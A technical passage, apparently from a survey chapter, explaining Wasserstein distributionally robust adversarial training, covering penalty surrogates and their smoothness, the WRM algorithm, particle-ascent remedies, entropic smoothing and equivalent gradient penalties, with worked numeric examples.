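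Mądry and colleagues had concluded from this theorem that a step against the gradient at any single worst perturbation would reduce the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient was not zero. The linear example contradicts this. At w = 0 with x = 0.2, the perturbation +0.5 is one of the worst and gives a gradient of 0.7. Stepping against that gradient to w = −0.1 raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.03. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that stepping against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss. Above the concavity threshold, the surrogate has only one maximiser, so a small enough step against its gradient cannot increase the surrogate.

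### Approximate smoothness

For a general smooth loss there is a limit on how far the pointwise gradient can jump. Any two perturbations of the same example lie within ε of it, so they are at most 2ε apart. Moving the input that far changes the parameter gradient by at most 2εL_θz. Liu and colleagues used this to prove that the pointwise adversarial loss h satisfies

‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θz

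At a kink, the bound applies to any subgradient, meaning any slope between those on the two sides. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, call a function with this kind of bound η-approximately smooth, where η is the constant term, 2εL_θz. This is ordinary smoothness when η is zero, but when η is positive the gradient can jump by as much as η however close θ₁ and θ₂ are. In the linear example, L_θz is 1 and the jump is exactly 2ε, so no smaller constant would work in general.

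The bound for the surrogate has the same two parts, except that the part due to the moving perturbation shrinks with ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Xiao and colleagues note that the pointwise loss would also be smooth if the unpenalised loss were strongly concave in the input, but they say this condition does not hold in practice.

In *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) objected that an upper bound with a constant term does not prove that the loss has a kink. The bound treats the worst perturbations at two values of θ as unrelated, although both depend on θ. If the worst perturbation changes with θ at a rate of at most C, the pointwise loss is smooth with constant L_θθ + C·L_θz. They found two situations in which this condition can hold near a given θ.

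The pointwise adversarial loss can also be smooth, for example when the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the permitted region, at a peak of the loss. If the loss curves downwards there by at least c in every direction, the smoothness constant is L_θθ + L_θz²/c, which is the lemma's constant with c in place of γ − L_zz (L_θz and L_zθ are equal for a twice-differentiable loss). The penalty provides downward curvature everywhere, whereas in the pointwise problem it must come from the loss itself.

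Flattening the loss therefore has opposite effects on the two constants. It reduces c, which raises the constant for the pointwise loss, and it reduces L_zz, which lowers the constant for the surrogate. Kanai and colleagues suggest that the first effect may be one reason why adversarial training is harder than ordinary training.

The other situation is a perturbation on the boundary of a Euclidean ball. For a linear classifier, the worst Euclidean perturbation lies along the weight vector and turns gradually as the weights change, so the loss has a kink only where all the weights are zero. With a limit of ε on each pixel, the worst perturbation is at a corner of a box. Each time a weight changes sign, one coordinate of the perturbation jumps by 2ε, so the loss has a kink wherever any weight is zero.

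For deep networks these results hold only while the adversary stays near the same local maximum. Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may have several maxima and the adversary may switch between them, which can produce a kink even with a Euclidean limit.

### What the penalty needs in order to work

Replacing the limit with a penalty does not guarantee smoothness. For the loss wx + x², with inputs between −1 and 1 and the clean input at 0, L_zz = 2. At γ = 3 the adversary maximises wx − x²/2, and the surrogate is w²/2 for w between −1 and 1. At γ = 1 it maximises wx + x²/2. The best input is then at one end of the interval, and the surrogate is |w| + ½, which has the same kink as the pointwise loss. So when γ is below the threshold, a penalised adversary's best input can jump between distant points, just as a pointwise adversary's can.

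Smoothness also depends on the choice of cost. With two inputs and the loss w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a cost of half the squared Euclidean distance adds (w₁² + w₂²)/(2γ) to the loss, which is smooth. A cost of half the square of the largest change to any input adds (|w₁| + |w₂|)²/(2γ) instead, and the slope of this term in w₁ jumps by 2|w₂|/γ at w₁ = 0. Sinha and colleagues noted that subtracting such a penalty does not add downward curvature in every direction, and that their computational guarantee no longer applies. If the cost is unsquared distance and the loss is linear in one unbounded input, the penalised loss equals the clean loss while |w| ≤ γ and is infinite beyond that.

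### Smoothness in the input

The lemma covers only how the surrogate changes with the parameters. The penalty worsens the surrogate's curvature with respect to the clean example z₀.

With the quadratic cost, the surrogate is the mirror image of a Moreau envelope, a standard tool for rounding off the kinks of a function one wants to minimise. The envelope of a function g at a point x is the smallest value, over all y, of g(y) + (γ/2)‖y − x‖². Setting g = −ℓ and reversing the sign of the result gives φ_γ. Renaud, Leclaire and Papadakis (2025), in *On the Moreau envelope properties of weakly convex functions*, collect the properties of this envelope for functions that become convex once one adds a suitable quadratic. The negative of a smooth loss is such a function, and their condition for a unique minimiser translates into γ > L_zz. (They put the penalty parameter in the denominator, so their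 γ is 1/γ here.)

The gradient of the surrogate with respect to z₀ is γ(T_γ(θ; z₀) − z₀). As shown earlier, this equals the loss's input gradient at the perturbed point, except at the edge of the permitted inputs. By the same argument as in the lemma, moving z₀ by one unit moves the destination by at most γ/(γ − L_zz) units. The surrogate is therefore smooth in the input with constant

γL_zz/(γ − L_zz)

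This number is always larger than L_zz. An example from Renaud and colleagues shows that a loss with constant upward curvature L reaches it exactly, since its surrogate has curvature γL/(γ − L). With L = 1, this curvature is 1.25 at γ = 5, 1.5 at γ = 3, 3 at γ = 1.5 and 11 at γ = 1.1. Downward curvature shrinks instead, from −L to −γL/(γ + L), because the adversary moves points on either side of a peak towards it, which makes the surrogate flatter there.

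So the penalty preserves smoothness more than it creates it. For the loss −|z|, the surrogate rounds off the kink at the maximum. But for the loss |z|, the surrogate is |z₀| + 1/(2γ), which still has a kink at its minimum.

The Moreau envelope is known for smoothing functions in minimisation, where it rounds the kinks at the bottoms of valleys. *A Smooth Approximation Framework for Weakly Convex Optimization* (Deng and Gao, 2025) uses it this way, and the closer the smooth version is to the original function, the faster its gradient may change. The same approach works on the parameters of an adversarially trained model, since training minimises over them. The pointwise adversarial loss is a maximum of smooth functions, so all its kinks are valley-shaped. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bases a training algorithm on this.

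### Smoothness of the trained model

Neither result implies that the trained model will have a smooth loss. L_zz is an assumption about the loss at every θ that training might visit, and minimising the average surrogate does not enforce it. In the earlier example with loss θz²/2 and γ = 3, the assumption fails once θ reaches 3 in training.

Similarly, a single network unit that computes s(wz), where s is a smooth function, has a second derivative of w²s″(wz), so doubling the weight can quadruple the curvature. Sinha and colleagues found smaller input gradients near test images after WRM training. But L_zz measures how quickly the gradient changes, so it can be large even if the gradient is small at one point.

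### ReLU networks

A ReLU outputs max(0, z), which has a valley-type kink at zero. Treated as a loss, it has the surrogate max(0, z₀ + 1/(2γ)), whose kink is just as sharp but sits at −1/(2γ). At that point the adversary does equally well by staying put or by moving 1/γ to the right. Raising γ moves the kink closer to zero but never removes it. L_zz is infinite for losses with such kinks, so no γ is above the threshold.

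The proof by Sinha and colleagues that the worst case is NP-hard to find for ReLU networks builds on work by Katz and colleagues on network verification. Katz and colleagues showed how to encode a logical formula in a ReLU network so that a perturbation with a high enough loss exists only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast method that always found the worst perturbation could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied.

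The proof covers perturbations limited to a box, as in pointwise training. When γ = 0, the penalised search over a box of permitted inputs is the same problem, so it is also hard. The proof does not show how hard the search is at larger γ. It also concerns the worst case among networks of this kind, and the search may be easier for networks that training produces.

Smooth units avoid the infinite L_zz. An exponential linear unit (ELU) with scale 1 outputs z when z is positive and exp(z) − 1 otherwise. Both pieces have slope 1 at zero, and the slope changes at a rate of at most 1. The slope of the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), changes at a rate of at most about 0.1. These bounds are for a single unit, and L_zz for a whole network also depends on its weights and depth.

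Sinha and colleagues compared ELUs and ReLUs on artificial data, where a point's label depended only on its distance from the origin. They trained small networks with hidden layers of four and two units. WRM produced a symmetric boundary around the origin with ELUs, as it should, but a lopsided one with ReLUs. This fits the theory, but it is one tiny example that they judged by eye.

### How often concavity held in practice

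Sinha and colleagues proposed testing for concavity by computing the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at each training example. This check is only approximate, because the penalised loss can be concave at the clean example but not further away. For the loss sin z with z₀ = 0 and γ = 0.1, the penalised loss has curvature −0.1 at the clean example, so the check succeeds, but it has several local maxima, including ones near 1.43 and −4.27.

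The 2018 experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, used a convolutional network with ELUs. They set γ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, which is about 0.37, or 0.74 under the half-squared cost. At this γ the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. The lemma requires strong concavity for every example, so even this carefully chosen case met the assumption only approximately.

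When they halved that γ to strengthen the adversary, concavity failed for more than 10% of the data, even though the network was small and the data set was easy. The guarantee no longer held, and they concluded that WRM had become a heuristic like the other methods.

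## Training with the penalty: the inner search, its convergence and strong adversaries

WRM is ordinary training with an added search for the perturbed version of each example. If γ exceeds L_zz, the search is fast and training provably converges. When γ is smaller, the search can stop at a poor perturbation. Later work either improves the search or replaces the problem with a smoother one.

### The WRM algorithm

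Sinha and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Draw an example z₀ from the training set.
2. Starting at z₀ and keeping θ fixed, climb the penalised loss ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀) by gradient ascent. Call the last point ẑ.
3. Replace θ with θ − α∇_θℓ(θ; ẑ), where α is the step size.

Implementations usually process a batch of examples at a time. The envelope formula justifies the third step.

With the half-squared cost, one ascent step of size s is

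z ← z + s[∇_zℓ(θ; z) − γ(z − z₀)]

The last term pulls z back towards the clean example, more strongly the further z has moved. PGD has no such term and instead clips z at the radius ε. PGD's step size also doesn't usually depend on the size of the gradient, whereas with the penalty an example in a flat region of the loss hardly moves.

With s = 1/γ, each step of the search becomes z ← z₀ + ∇_zℓ(θ; z)/γ. The gradient changes by at most L_zz per unit of distance, so each step multiplies the distance to the best point by at most L_zz/γ. In the earlier example with loss z²/2, γ = 3 and a clean point at 1, the first four steps give 1.333, 1.444, 1.481 and 1.494, approaching the best point at 1.5.

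Sinha and colleagues took 15 ascent steps per example in their experiments. With step size 1/γ, 15 steps shrink the initial distance to the maximiser by a factor of more than 32,000 when γ = 2L_zz, but may leave about a quarter of it when γ = 1.1L_zz.

### The convergence theorem

Let F(θ) be the average surrogate over the distribution that supplies the examples. WRM follows the gradient of F only roughly, because it uses a few examples at a time and perturbs them imperfectly. The theorem of Sinha and colleagues bounds the effect of both errors when the loss is not convex in θ. It assumes that γ > L_zz and that every search ends within τ of the highest penalised loss. After T steps with a suitable constant step size,

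(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ Cσ√(L_φΔ/T) + 2L_θz²τ/(γ − L_zz)

C is a constant and does not affect the rate. The published theorem has √8, although the steps of the proof give √18 for large T.

The left side is the average squared size of the gradient during training. When this average is close to zero, a typical θₜ is nearly stationary, so small changes to it barely affect F. For a non-convex loss, a stationary point may still be a poor local minimum or a saddle point.

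The first term on the right falls as 1/√T, the same rate as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex loss. It limits the squared gradient, so halving the limit on the gradient itself takes 16 times as many steps. The other quantities in this term are:

- σ, which measures how much the gradient varies from one example to another.
- Δ, the gap between the starting value of F and its lowest possible value.
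- L_φ, the smoothness constant of the surrogate from the previous section, L_θθ + L_θz L_zθ/(γ − L_zz).

The second term is an error floor that further training does not remove. Strong concavity guarantees that ẑ is within √(2τ/(γ − L_zz)) of the best perturbation. Multiplying that distance by L_θz bounds the error in the parameter gradient, and squaring the result gives the floor. With L_θz = 1 and τ = 0.01, the floor is 0.01 if γ exceeds L_zz by 2, and 0.2 if it exceeds L_zz by 0.1. Extra ascent steps lower τ quickly because each one shrinks the remaining distance to the best perturbation by a constant factor.

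### Running time and the choice of γ

In the 2018 implementation, WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, as did other adversarial training methods of the time. Each ascent step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the number of steps determines most of the training time.

Choosing γ is harder, because one can't simply compute L_zz for a deep network and set γ just above it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that even the Lipschitz constant of a network's output is NP-hard to compute, and that the known upper bounds for AlexNet are around a million. L_zz is generally even harder to compute because it depends on second derivatives.

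Sinha and colleagues used γ = 2 on their artificial data (4 under the half-squared cost) and found the penalised loss strongly concave over the training set. For MNIST they set γ to 0.04 times the average length of an image vector, but this formula does not apply to other data sets because γ is measured in loss per unit of squared distance. If someone doubles every input value and adjusts the network to match, γ must fall to a quarter of its old value to keep the same adversary, but the formula would double it.

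The break-even point is a more widely applicable guide. Under the half-squared cost, moving an example a distance r increases the penalised objective only if it raises the loss by more than γr²/2. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models at λ = 30, which is γ = 60 here, and tested them against attacks of Euclidean radius 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in training, the penalty for a move of 0.5 is 7.5. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so the move increases the objective only if it reduces that probability by a factor of more than 1,800. A penalty far too small to guarantee concavity can therefore still rule out most perturbations as large as the test attack.

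Sinha and colleagues trained MNIST models at a range of γ values and attacked them all with the same penalised adversary. Lowering γ reduced test error, but with diminishing returns. They considered this consistent with their theory, which offers no efficient way to compute the surrogate at small γ.

### Costs based on the largest pixel change

For the usual attacks on images, the natural transport cost is half the square of the largest change to any pixel. This cost lacks curvature in some directions, as noted in the previous section, so no γ is large enough to guarantee concavity. Once the adversary has changed one pixel by 0.1, it can change every other pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction without increasing the transport cost. If the loss curves upwards as one of those other pixels varies, so does the penalised loss, which may then have separate peaks at changes of −0.1 and +0.1.

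Plain gradient ascent is also slow here. The penalty has a non-zero gradient only at the pixels with the largest change, so at each step it restrains very few of them. Sinha and colleagues proposed a heuristic based on proximal algorithms, which handle the smooth and non-smooth parts of a problem in separate steps. It alternates between two operations:

1. Take a gradient step of size s on the loss alone, ignoring the penalty.
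2. Let vᵢ be the size of the total change so far to pixel i. Find the threshold b for which Σᵢ max(vᵢ − b, 0) = γsb, and cut every larger change down to b.

The second operation finds the exact best compromise between staying close to the first operation's result and reducing the penalty. Sorting the changes is enough to find b. For example, if three pixels have changed by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and γs = 1, then b = 0.3 and the changes become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

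This is like the clipping in PGD, except that the threshold adapts to each example and each step. The heuristic makes the penalty act on all the pixels that exceed the threshold, but it cannot add the missing curvature, so the search may still end at a local maximum.

### Why separate searches fall short at small γ

Below the concavity threshold, WRM's search climbs to whichever peak it reaches from the clean example. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call this method particle ascent and ask how much its mistakes matter. Define the shortfall of a search as the true average surrogate minus the average penalised loss that the search achieves. They proved that if the loss is convex in θ, the average of the parameters over H training steps has a value of F that exceeds the minimum by at most

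MD/√H + the average shortfall

Here M bounds the size of the loss's parameter gradient and D is the initial distance to the best parameters. The result holds for every positive γ, so a good enough search can replace the condition γ > L_zz. Deep networks do not satisfy the convexity assumption. It is reasonable to expect a similar result near their local minima, but there is no proof.

The inner search assigns a perturbed point to each clean example. If exchanging some of these perturbed points between examples lowers the total transport cost, the search's result is worse than it could be, because the exchange leaves the set of perturbed points and their total loss unchanged. A map is cyclically monotone if no such exchange lowers the cost. On a line, such a map keeps the points in order.

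The optimal transport map always has this property. For each clean example, the loss minus the transport penalty is at least as high at its own destination as at any other example's. When these inequalities are added over any exchange of destinations, the losses cancel, which shows that the original assignment has a total transport cost no higher than the exchanged one. Yann Brenier proved a similar property in 1991 for the minimum-cost way of turning one given distribution into another when the first has a density. Here the optimisation also determines the second distribution, and the data can be a finite sample.

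Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that the shortfall is at least γ times the wasted transport cost. Particle ascent with small enough steps never wastes any on a line, but it can in two dimensions. In their example, the loss has a hill of height 200 centred at (6, 2) and one of height 500 at (−6, −2), the clean points are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and γ = 6. Particle ascent moves the first point to (2.17, 1.98) on the lower hill and the second to (−3.96, −2.00) on the higher one. The average transport cost is 9.15, but exchanging the destinations would reduce it to 7.00. This waste of 2.15 accounts for a shortfall of about 13.

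The total shortfall is much larger. The first point stopped at a penalised loss of 126, but it would have 415 at the second point's destination. The average over both points is about 259, compared with a best possible value of about 405. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the first point reaching a poor local maximum, and only a small part from the crossed paths.

Such mistakes can stop training. The same paper subtracts a constant b from the hills and multiplies the result by a single model parameter θ between 0 and 1. It sets b to the average height that particle ascent reaches, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero at the starting value θ = 1, and training never changes θ. With the correct perturbations, the gradient would be about 163, and training would reduce θ. This choice of b is deliberate, but the example proves that a failed search can produce a false stationary point.

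When labels are fixed, as in the image experiments of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, the optimal map has to be cyclically monotone only within each class. The monotonicity result relies on the losses cancelling, which happens only if the loss at a destination is the same whichever example arrives there. With fixed labels, the loss also depends on the example's label. Suppose one class lies to the left of a line and another to the right. The best attack pushes each class towards the other, and at small γ the two may cross. Exchanging their destinations would reduce the transport penalty but undo the attack.

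### Multi-start particle ascent

Their first remedy, multi-start particle ascent (MPA), lets the examples in a batch share what their searches find. For a batch of B examples, it works as follows:

1. Form a pool of B candidate points, which at first are the clean examples themselves.
2. For each clean example, choose the candidate in the pool with the highest loss minus penalty. Several examples may choose the same candidate.
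3. From each chosen point, take K steps of gradient ascent on that example's own penalised loss. The results form the new pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for R rounds, then reassign once more.
5. Update θ at the resulting perturbed examples, as in WRM.

In the two-hill example, the first point's penalised loss is about 34 at its own clean position and about 61 at the second point's, so it moves to the second position before any ascent and then climbs the higher hill. The final reassignment ensures that no example in the batch would have a higher penalised loss at another's perturbed point, which also makes the assignment cyclically monotone within the batch.

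Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also proved that the pool stops changing after finitely many rounds if the loss is analytic, which excludes ReLU networks, and each ascent reaches a stationary point. They further showed that, for every positive γ, MPA comes within any chosen tolerance of the true average surrogate with high probability if the batch is large enough. In a very large batch, some clean example almost certainly lies close to nearly every best destination, so the first reassignment already lands near the right peak.

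The batch size this requires is impractically large for images. As the tolerance shrinks, the theorem's bound grows at least as fast as the tolerance to the power −m/2, where m is the number of inputs. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by about 10⁴⁶². The CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 256 images. The theorem also assumes that the data distribution has a positive density everywhere, but pixel values are bounded. Any benefit of MPA on images must therefore come from sharing candidates in small batches, for which there is no such guarantee.

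With a small batch, MPA can even do worse than particle ascent, because the first jump may move an example away from a better peak near its clean position. Ascending before the first reassignment would prevent this but would lose the large-batch guarantee. In the experiments, reassigning first gave a smaller shortfall than ascending first. Each reassignment compares every example with every candidate, so the computation it requires grows with B². On CIFAR-10, training took 3,612 seconds with MPA, 1,320 with particle ascent and 659 with pointwise adversarial training.

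### Transport maps from input-convex networks

MPA produces perturbed points for one batch and starts again with the next. The second remedy trains a separate network to be the adversary's transport map, which carries over between batches and applies to new examples. Monotonicity can be built into this network because, by a classical theorem, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or a subgradient, where the function has a kink). In the one-dimensional example at γ = 3, the transport map z → 1.5z is the derivative of the convex function 0.75z².

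Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore use an input-convex neural network, whose single output ψ(z) is a convex function of its input. Each hidden layer combines the previous layer's outputs using positive weights, adds a linear function of the original input, and applies a convex, non-decreasing activation such as softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU. These operations preserve convexity. Storing the logarithms of these positive weights ensures that they stay positive during training. A convex quadratic term at the output adds flexibility, and its rank largely controls how complicated the map can be.

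The perturbed example is the gradient ∇ψ(z₀), computed by automatic differentiation. Training starts with ψ(z) close to ½‖z‖², whose gradient maps every example to itself. For each batch, the algorithm takes K ascent steps on the parameters of ψ to increase the average loss minus penalty, then one descent step on θ.

Monotonicity is necessary for the best attack but does not guarantee a good one, since the map that moves nothing is also monotone. A network with softplus activations gives a continuous map, but the true transport map can jump where two destinations are equally good. In classification, a monotone map that depends only on the image cannot move two classes past each other, so the convex function must either take the label as a second input or be defined separately for each class.

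On CIFAR-10, the average squared distance measured for particle ascent exceeded the minimum possible by only 0.0008, compared with 0.0005 for MPA and about 0.0000001 for the input-convex map. At λ = 30, an excess of 0.0008 implies a shortfall of at least 0.024, which is small for a classification loss. MPA and the input-convex map both gave higher accuracy under attack than particle ascent. The example with two hills suggests that this improvement may come more from better destinations than from shorter routes.

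The input-convex method took 4,037 seconds to train, compared with 11,051 seconds for an unconstrained network in the same role. Particle ascent took about a third as long as the input-convex method in Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' own timings, although they describe the input-convex method as faster than every other DRO baseline.

### Smoothing the supremum

Another approach gives up the search for a single worst perturbation and averages over many, giving most of the weight to the most damaging. It needs a reference distribution π from which one can easily draw points, and a smoothing parameter β > 0. Entropic smoothing replaces the surrogate with

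φ_γ,β(θ; z₀) = β log E_{z∼π}[ exp( (ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀))/β ) ]

If π has a density, the expectation is an integral over all perturbed points. The parameter gradient is a weighted average of the loss's gradients at these points, with weights proportional to the exponentials. When two points are equally good, they share the weight, and a small change in θ moves only a little of it from one to the other. The gradient therefore doesn't jump, even if γ does not exceed L_zz. The smoothing weakens as β falls, and the bound on the gradient's rate of change grows like 1/β.

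The smoothed value is biased downwards and never exceeds the true surrogate, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials cannot exceed the maximum. In the one-dimensional example with γ = 3 and z₀ = 1, the surrogate is 0.75. If π is uniform between −5 and 5, the smoothed value is 0.462 at β = 0.1, 0.710 at β = 0.01 and 0.745 at β = 0.001. These errors add up over dimensions, so with 3,072 inputs that all behave this way, the error at β = 0.01 would be about 124, whereas the loss of an image classifier does not grow with the number of pixels.

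Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, analysed the version that minimises over θ and γ together for a hard budget ρ. The main theorem is that, for any tolerance, if β is small enough, every gradient of the smoothed objective is within that tolerance of a subgradient of the original objective at a nearby point. Every stationary point of the smoothed problem is therefore close to a stationary point of the original.

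The words "at a nearby point" are necessary. A smoothed version of |w| may have slope 0.3 at a tiny positive w, where the true slope is 1. Making β smaller does not rule this out, but 0.3 is a valid subgradient of |w| at zero, which is very close to w. Le points out that, for this reason, an earlier claim of a uniform bound at the same point cannot hold in general.

The theorem assumes that γ stays above some positive minimum and that the loss grows more slowly than this minimum times the transport cost. Le acknowledges that the conditions found to keep the best γ away from zero may conflict with this assumption. A fixed γ, as in WRM, avoids the problem.

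With a quadratic cost and further regularity conditions, the bias is of order β|log β|. If training sets β proportional to 1/k at step k, the error bound after N steps is of order log N/√N, plus a sampling error. For losses that are convex in θ, the bound applies to the excess of the objective over its minimum. For other losses, it applies to the squared gradient norm of the objective's Moreau envelope, a measure of distance from a stationary point. Apart from the logarithm, the rate matches WRM's, and it doesn't require concavity in the input. The remaining error floor comes from sampling instead of inexact ascent.

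That sampling error is the main practical obstacle. A program must replace the expectation with an average over m draws from π, and Le gives no practical rule for choosing m. If π is uniform over all possible 32 × 32 colour images, the chance that a draw lands within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of a given image is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. A usable scheme must therefore draw points near each clean example, and even there most draws will miss the few directions that greatly increase the loss.

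The stochastic smoothing framework of Liu, Khan and colleagues uses the same log-average of exponentials and solves a series of problems with decreasing β. This removes the smoothing bias in the limit, but the later problems have high curvature and need small steps. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues timed two other entropic methods on CIFAR-10, one that estimated the logarithm by random sampling and one that moved a cloud of points around each image. These methods took 6,241 and 6,396 seconds, nearly five times as long as particle ascent.

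### Adding noise to the input

Random noise can smooth the loss itself, which makes the inner search easier. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation κ to every input value and average the loss over the noise. If the original loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, the averaged loss has

L_zz ≤ √(2/π) G/κ ≈ 0.8G/κ

This is finite even for a ReLU network, whose own L_zz is infinite. The loss |z| attains the bound because, after smoothing, its slope at zero changes at a rate of about 0.8/κ. Any γ above 0.8G/κ therefore makes the penalised loss strongly concave, so WRM's search has a single peak again.

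The model then trains on a different loss, which can differ from the original by up to Gκ√m for inputs of dimension m. The guarantee also covers only short moves, because an example moves by at most G/γ, which is less than 1.25κ when γ is above the threshold. The noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 55κ, over 40 times that distance. Protection against such short moves may still be useful, because adversarial directions are much more damaging than random ones. A larger κ would allow a stronger adversary, but it would also hide more of the image.

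Noise also increases the running time, because each ascent step averages over several noisy copies of the example and each copy needs its own pass through the network. With a fixed, finite set of copies, a ReLU loss still has kinks, though each is smaller. Drawing fresh noise at every step avoids the bias from using a fixed set, but it makes the ascent random, so the search settles near the peak and doesn't reach it exactly unless the step size shrinks.

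## The penalty as a limit on how fast the loss changes with the input

When the penalty weight γ is large, the adversary moves each example only a short distance, over which a smooth loss is almost linear. The adversary's gain therefore depends on the slope of the loss at the clean example, and training is nearly the same as ordinary training plus a penalty on input gradients. One can use this simpler form to compare the Wasserstein penalty directly with a fixed radius.

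### A penalty on the squared gradient

Write g for ∇_zℓ(θ; z₀), the input gradient at the clean example. If the adversary moves the input by Δ, the loss rises by about g·Δ, and the half-squared cost takes away γ‖Δ‖²/2. The best move is Δ = g/γ, which gains ‖g‖²/(2γ). So

φ_γ(θ; z₀) ≈ ℓ(θ; z₀) + ‖g‖²/(2γ)

Over a move Δ, the loss differs from its linear approximation by at most L_zz‖Δ‖²/2. If γ exceeds L_zz and the moves stay within the permitted inputs, the exact gain therefore lies between ‖g‖²/(2(γ + L_zz)) and ‖g‖²/(2(γ − L_zz)). At γ = 10L_zz, the exact gain is within about 11% of the estimate ‖g‖²/(2γ). At γ = 2L_zz, it could be anywhere from two thirds of the estimate to twice the estimate, so the approximation is accurate only when γ is well above the concavity threshold.

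In the two-point example with loss z²/2, the gradients at 1 and 2 are 1 and 2, and the mean of their squares is 2.5. The clean average loss is 1.25, so the approximate surrogate is 1.25 + 1.25/γ. At γ = 30 this gives 1.2917, and the exact value is 1.2931. At γ = 3 it gives 1.667, but the exact value is 1.875, so the approximation misses a third of the adversary's gain.

### Three gradient penalties

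A hard budget ρ on the average transport cost leads to a different penalty, δ times the root mean square gradient, where δ = √(2ρ) is the radius of the ball in the order-2 distance W₂. By the duality formula, the worst-case loss is the minimum over γ of γρ plus the average surrogate. With the approximation in place of the surrogate, the part that depends on γ is γρ + G/(2γ), where G is the mean of ‖g‖² over the data. This is smallest at γ = √(G/(2ρ)), where it equals √(2ρ)·√G = δ√G.

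A pointwise adversary raises the loss on each example by about ε‖g‖_*. The dual norm ‖g‖_* is the largest value of g·Δ over all moves Δ of length 1. If length is Euclidean, the dual norm is also the Euclidean norm. If length is the largest change to any pixel, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, which is why many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the loss.

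García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks*, cover both kinds of budget in one theorem. For a ball of radius δ in the order-p distance, with p between 2 and infinity, the worst-case loss is the clean loss plus

δ (E‖g‖_*^q)^(1/q), where q = p/(p − 1)

The approximation error is at most a constant times δ², and the same constant works for every θ if a single bound on the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input holds for all θ. With a Wasserstein distance of order 2, the penalty uses the root mean square of the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. With infinite order, which limits the largest distance any point moves rather than an average distance, the penalty uses the mean.

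The following table shows what each adversary adds to the clean loss, to first order, for two examples whose gradients have the same mean size.

| Sizes of the two gradients | Penalty weight γ | Average budget, δ = √(2ρ) | Fixed radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.125/γ | 1.5δ | 1.5ε |
| 1 and 2 | 1.25/γ | 1.58δ | 1.5ε |
| 0 and 3 | 2.25/γ | 2.12δ | 1.5ε |

A fixed radius allows the same movement in all three cases. The other two adversaries move an example further where the loss is steeper, so training against them favours reducing the largest gradients first.

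Halving every gradient halves the last two penalties but divides the first by four. The squared penalty therefore falls more and more slowly as gradients shrink towards zero, while the other two fall at a constant rate. The penalties w²/(2γ) and ε|w| in the earlier linear example differed in the same way, which is why the pointwise loss had a kink.

The first and last penalties are averages over examples, so a small batch is enough to estimate them. A root mean square depends on the whole data set. Bai and colleagues re-estimate it from a tenth of the training set at each batch when they use the order-2 formula for attacks and training.

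### When the cost is the distance itself

Suppose the adversary pays γ per unit of distance instead of per unit of half-squared distance. Let Lip be the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the input, the steepest average slope between any two points. If γ is at least Lip, no move gains more than it costs, and the surrogate equals the clean loss. If the loss keeps rising faster than γ per unit of distance however far one goes, the surrogate is infinite. Putting γ = Lip into the duality formula bounds the worst-case loss for an average distance ρ:

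worst-case loss ≤ clean loss + ρ·Lip

The two sides are equal if the surrogate is infinite for every γ below Lip. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, proved equality under four conditions:

- The model is linear, with weights w.
- The loss is a convex, Lipschitz function of the model's output for each label.
- Every vector is a permitted input.
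- The adversary cannot change labels.

For logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard linear classifiers, the added term is then exactly ρ‖w‖_*. Statisticians had long used such penalties on the weights to prevent overfitting.

Convexity matters because a convex function is steepest far out, so the adversary can reach the steepest slope by moving points far enough. Near-optimal attacks move a tiny fraction of the weight very far away, as in Gao and Kleywegt's example with the loss max(0, z − a). Such attacks are impossible on images because pixel values are bounded.

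Suppose an adversary attacks the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−2x)) at a clean point x = 1 and can move the point's weight an average distance of 0.1. If inputs are unbounded, the adversary can raise the loss by almost 0.2. If inputs must lie between −1 and 1, the best attack moves 5% of the weight to −1 and raises the loss by 0.1. Moving the whole point by 0.1 raises it by only 0.026. The Lipschitz penalty depends on the steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from all the data, while the squared-gradient penalty depends on the slopes at the data.

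### Losses with kinks

The gradient formulas so far assume a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2022) replaces the gradient with two kinds of slope. The local slope at a point is the fastest rate at which the loss rises over arbitrarily short moves, and it equals ‖g‖_* wherever a gradient exists. The global slope is the fastest average rate of rise from that point to any other. For orders p greater than 1, the variation of the loss is the average of the local slopes, taken with the exponent q above. For order 1, it is the largest global slope at any data point. Robust training then approximately minimises the clean loss plus the radius times the variation.

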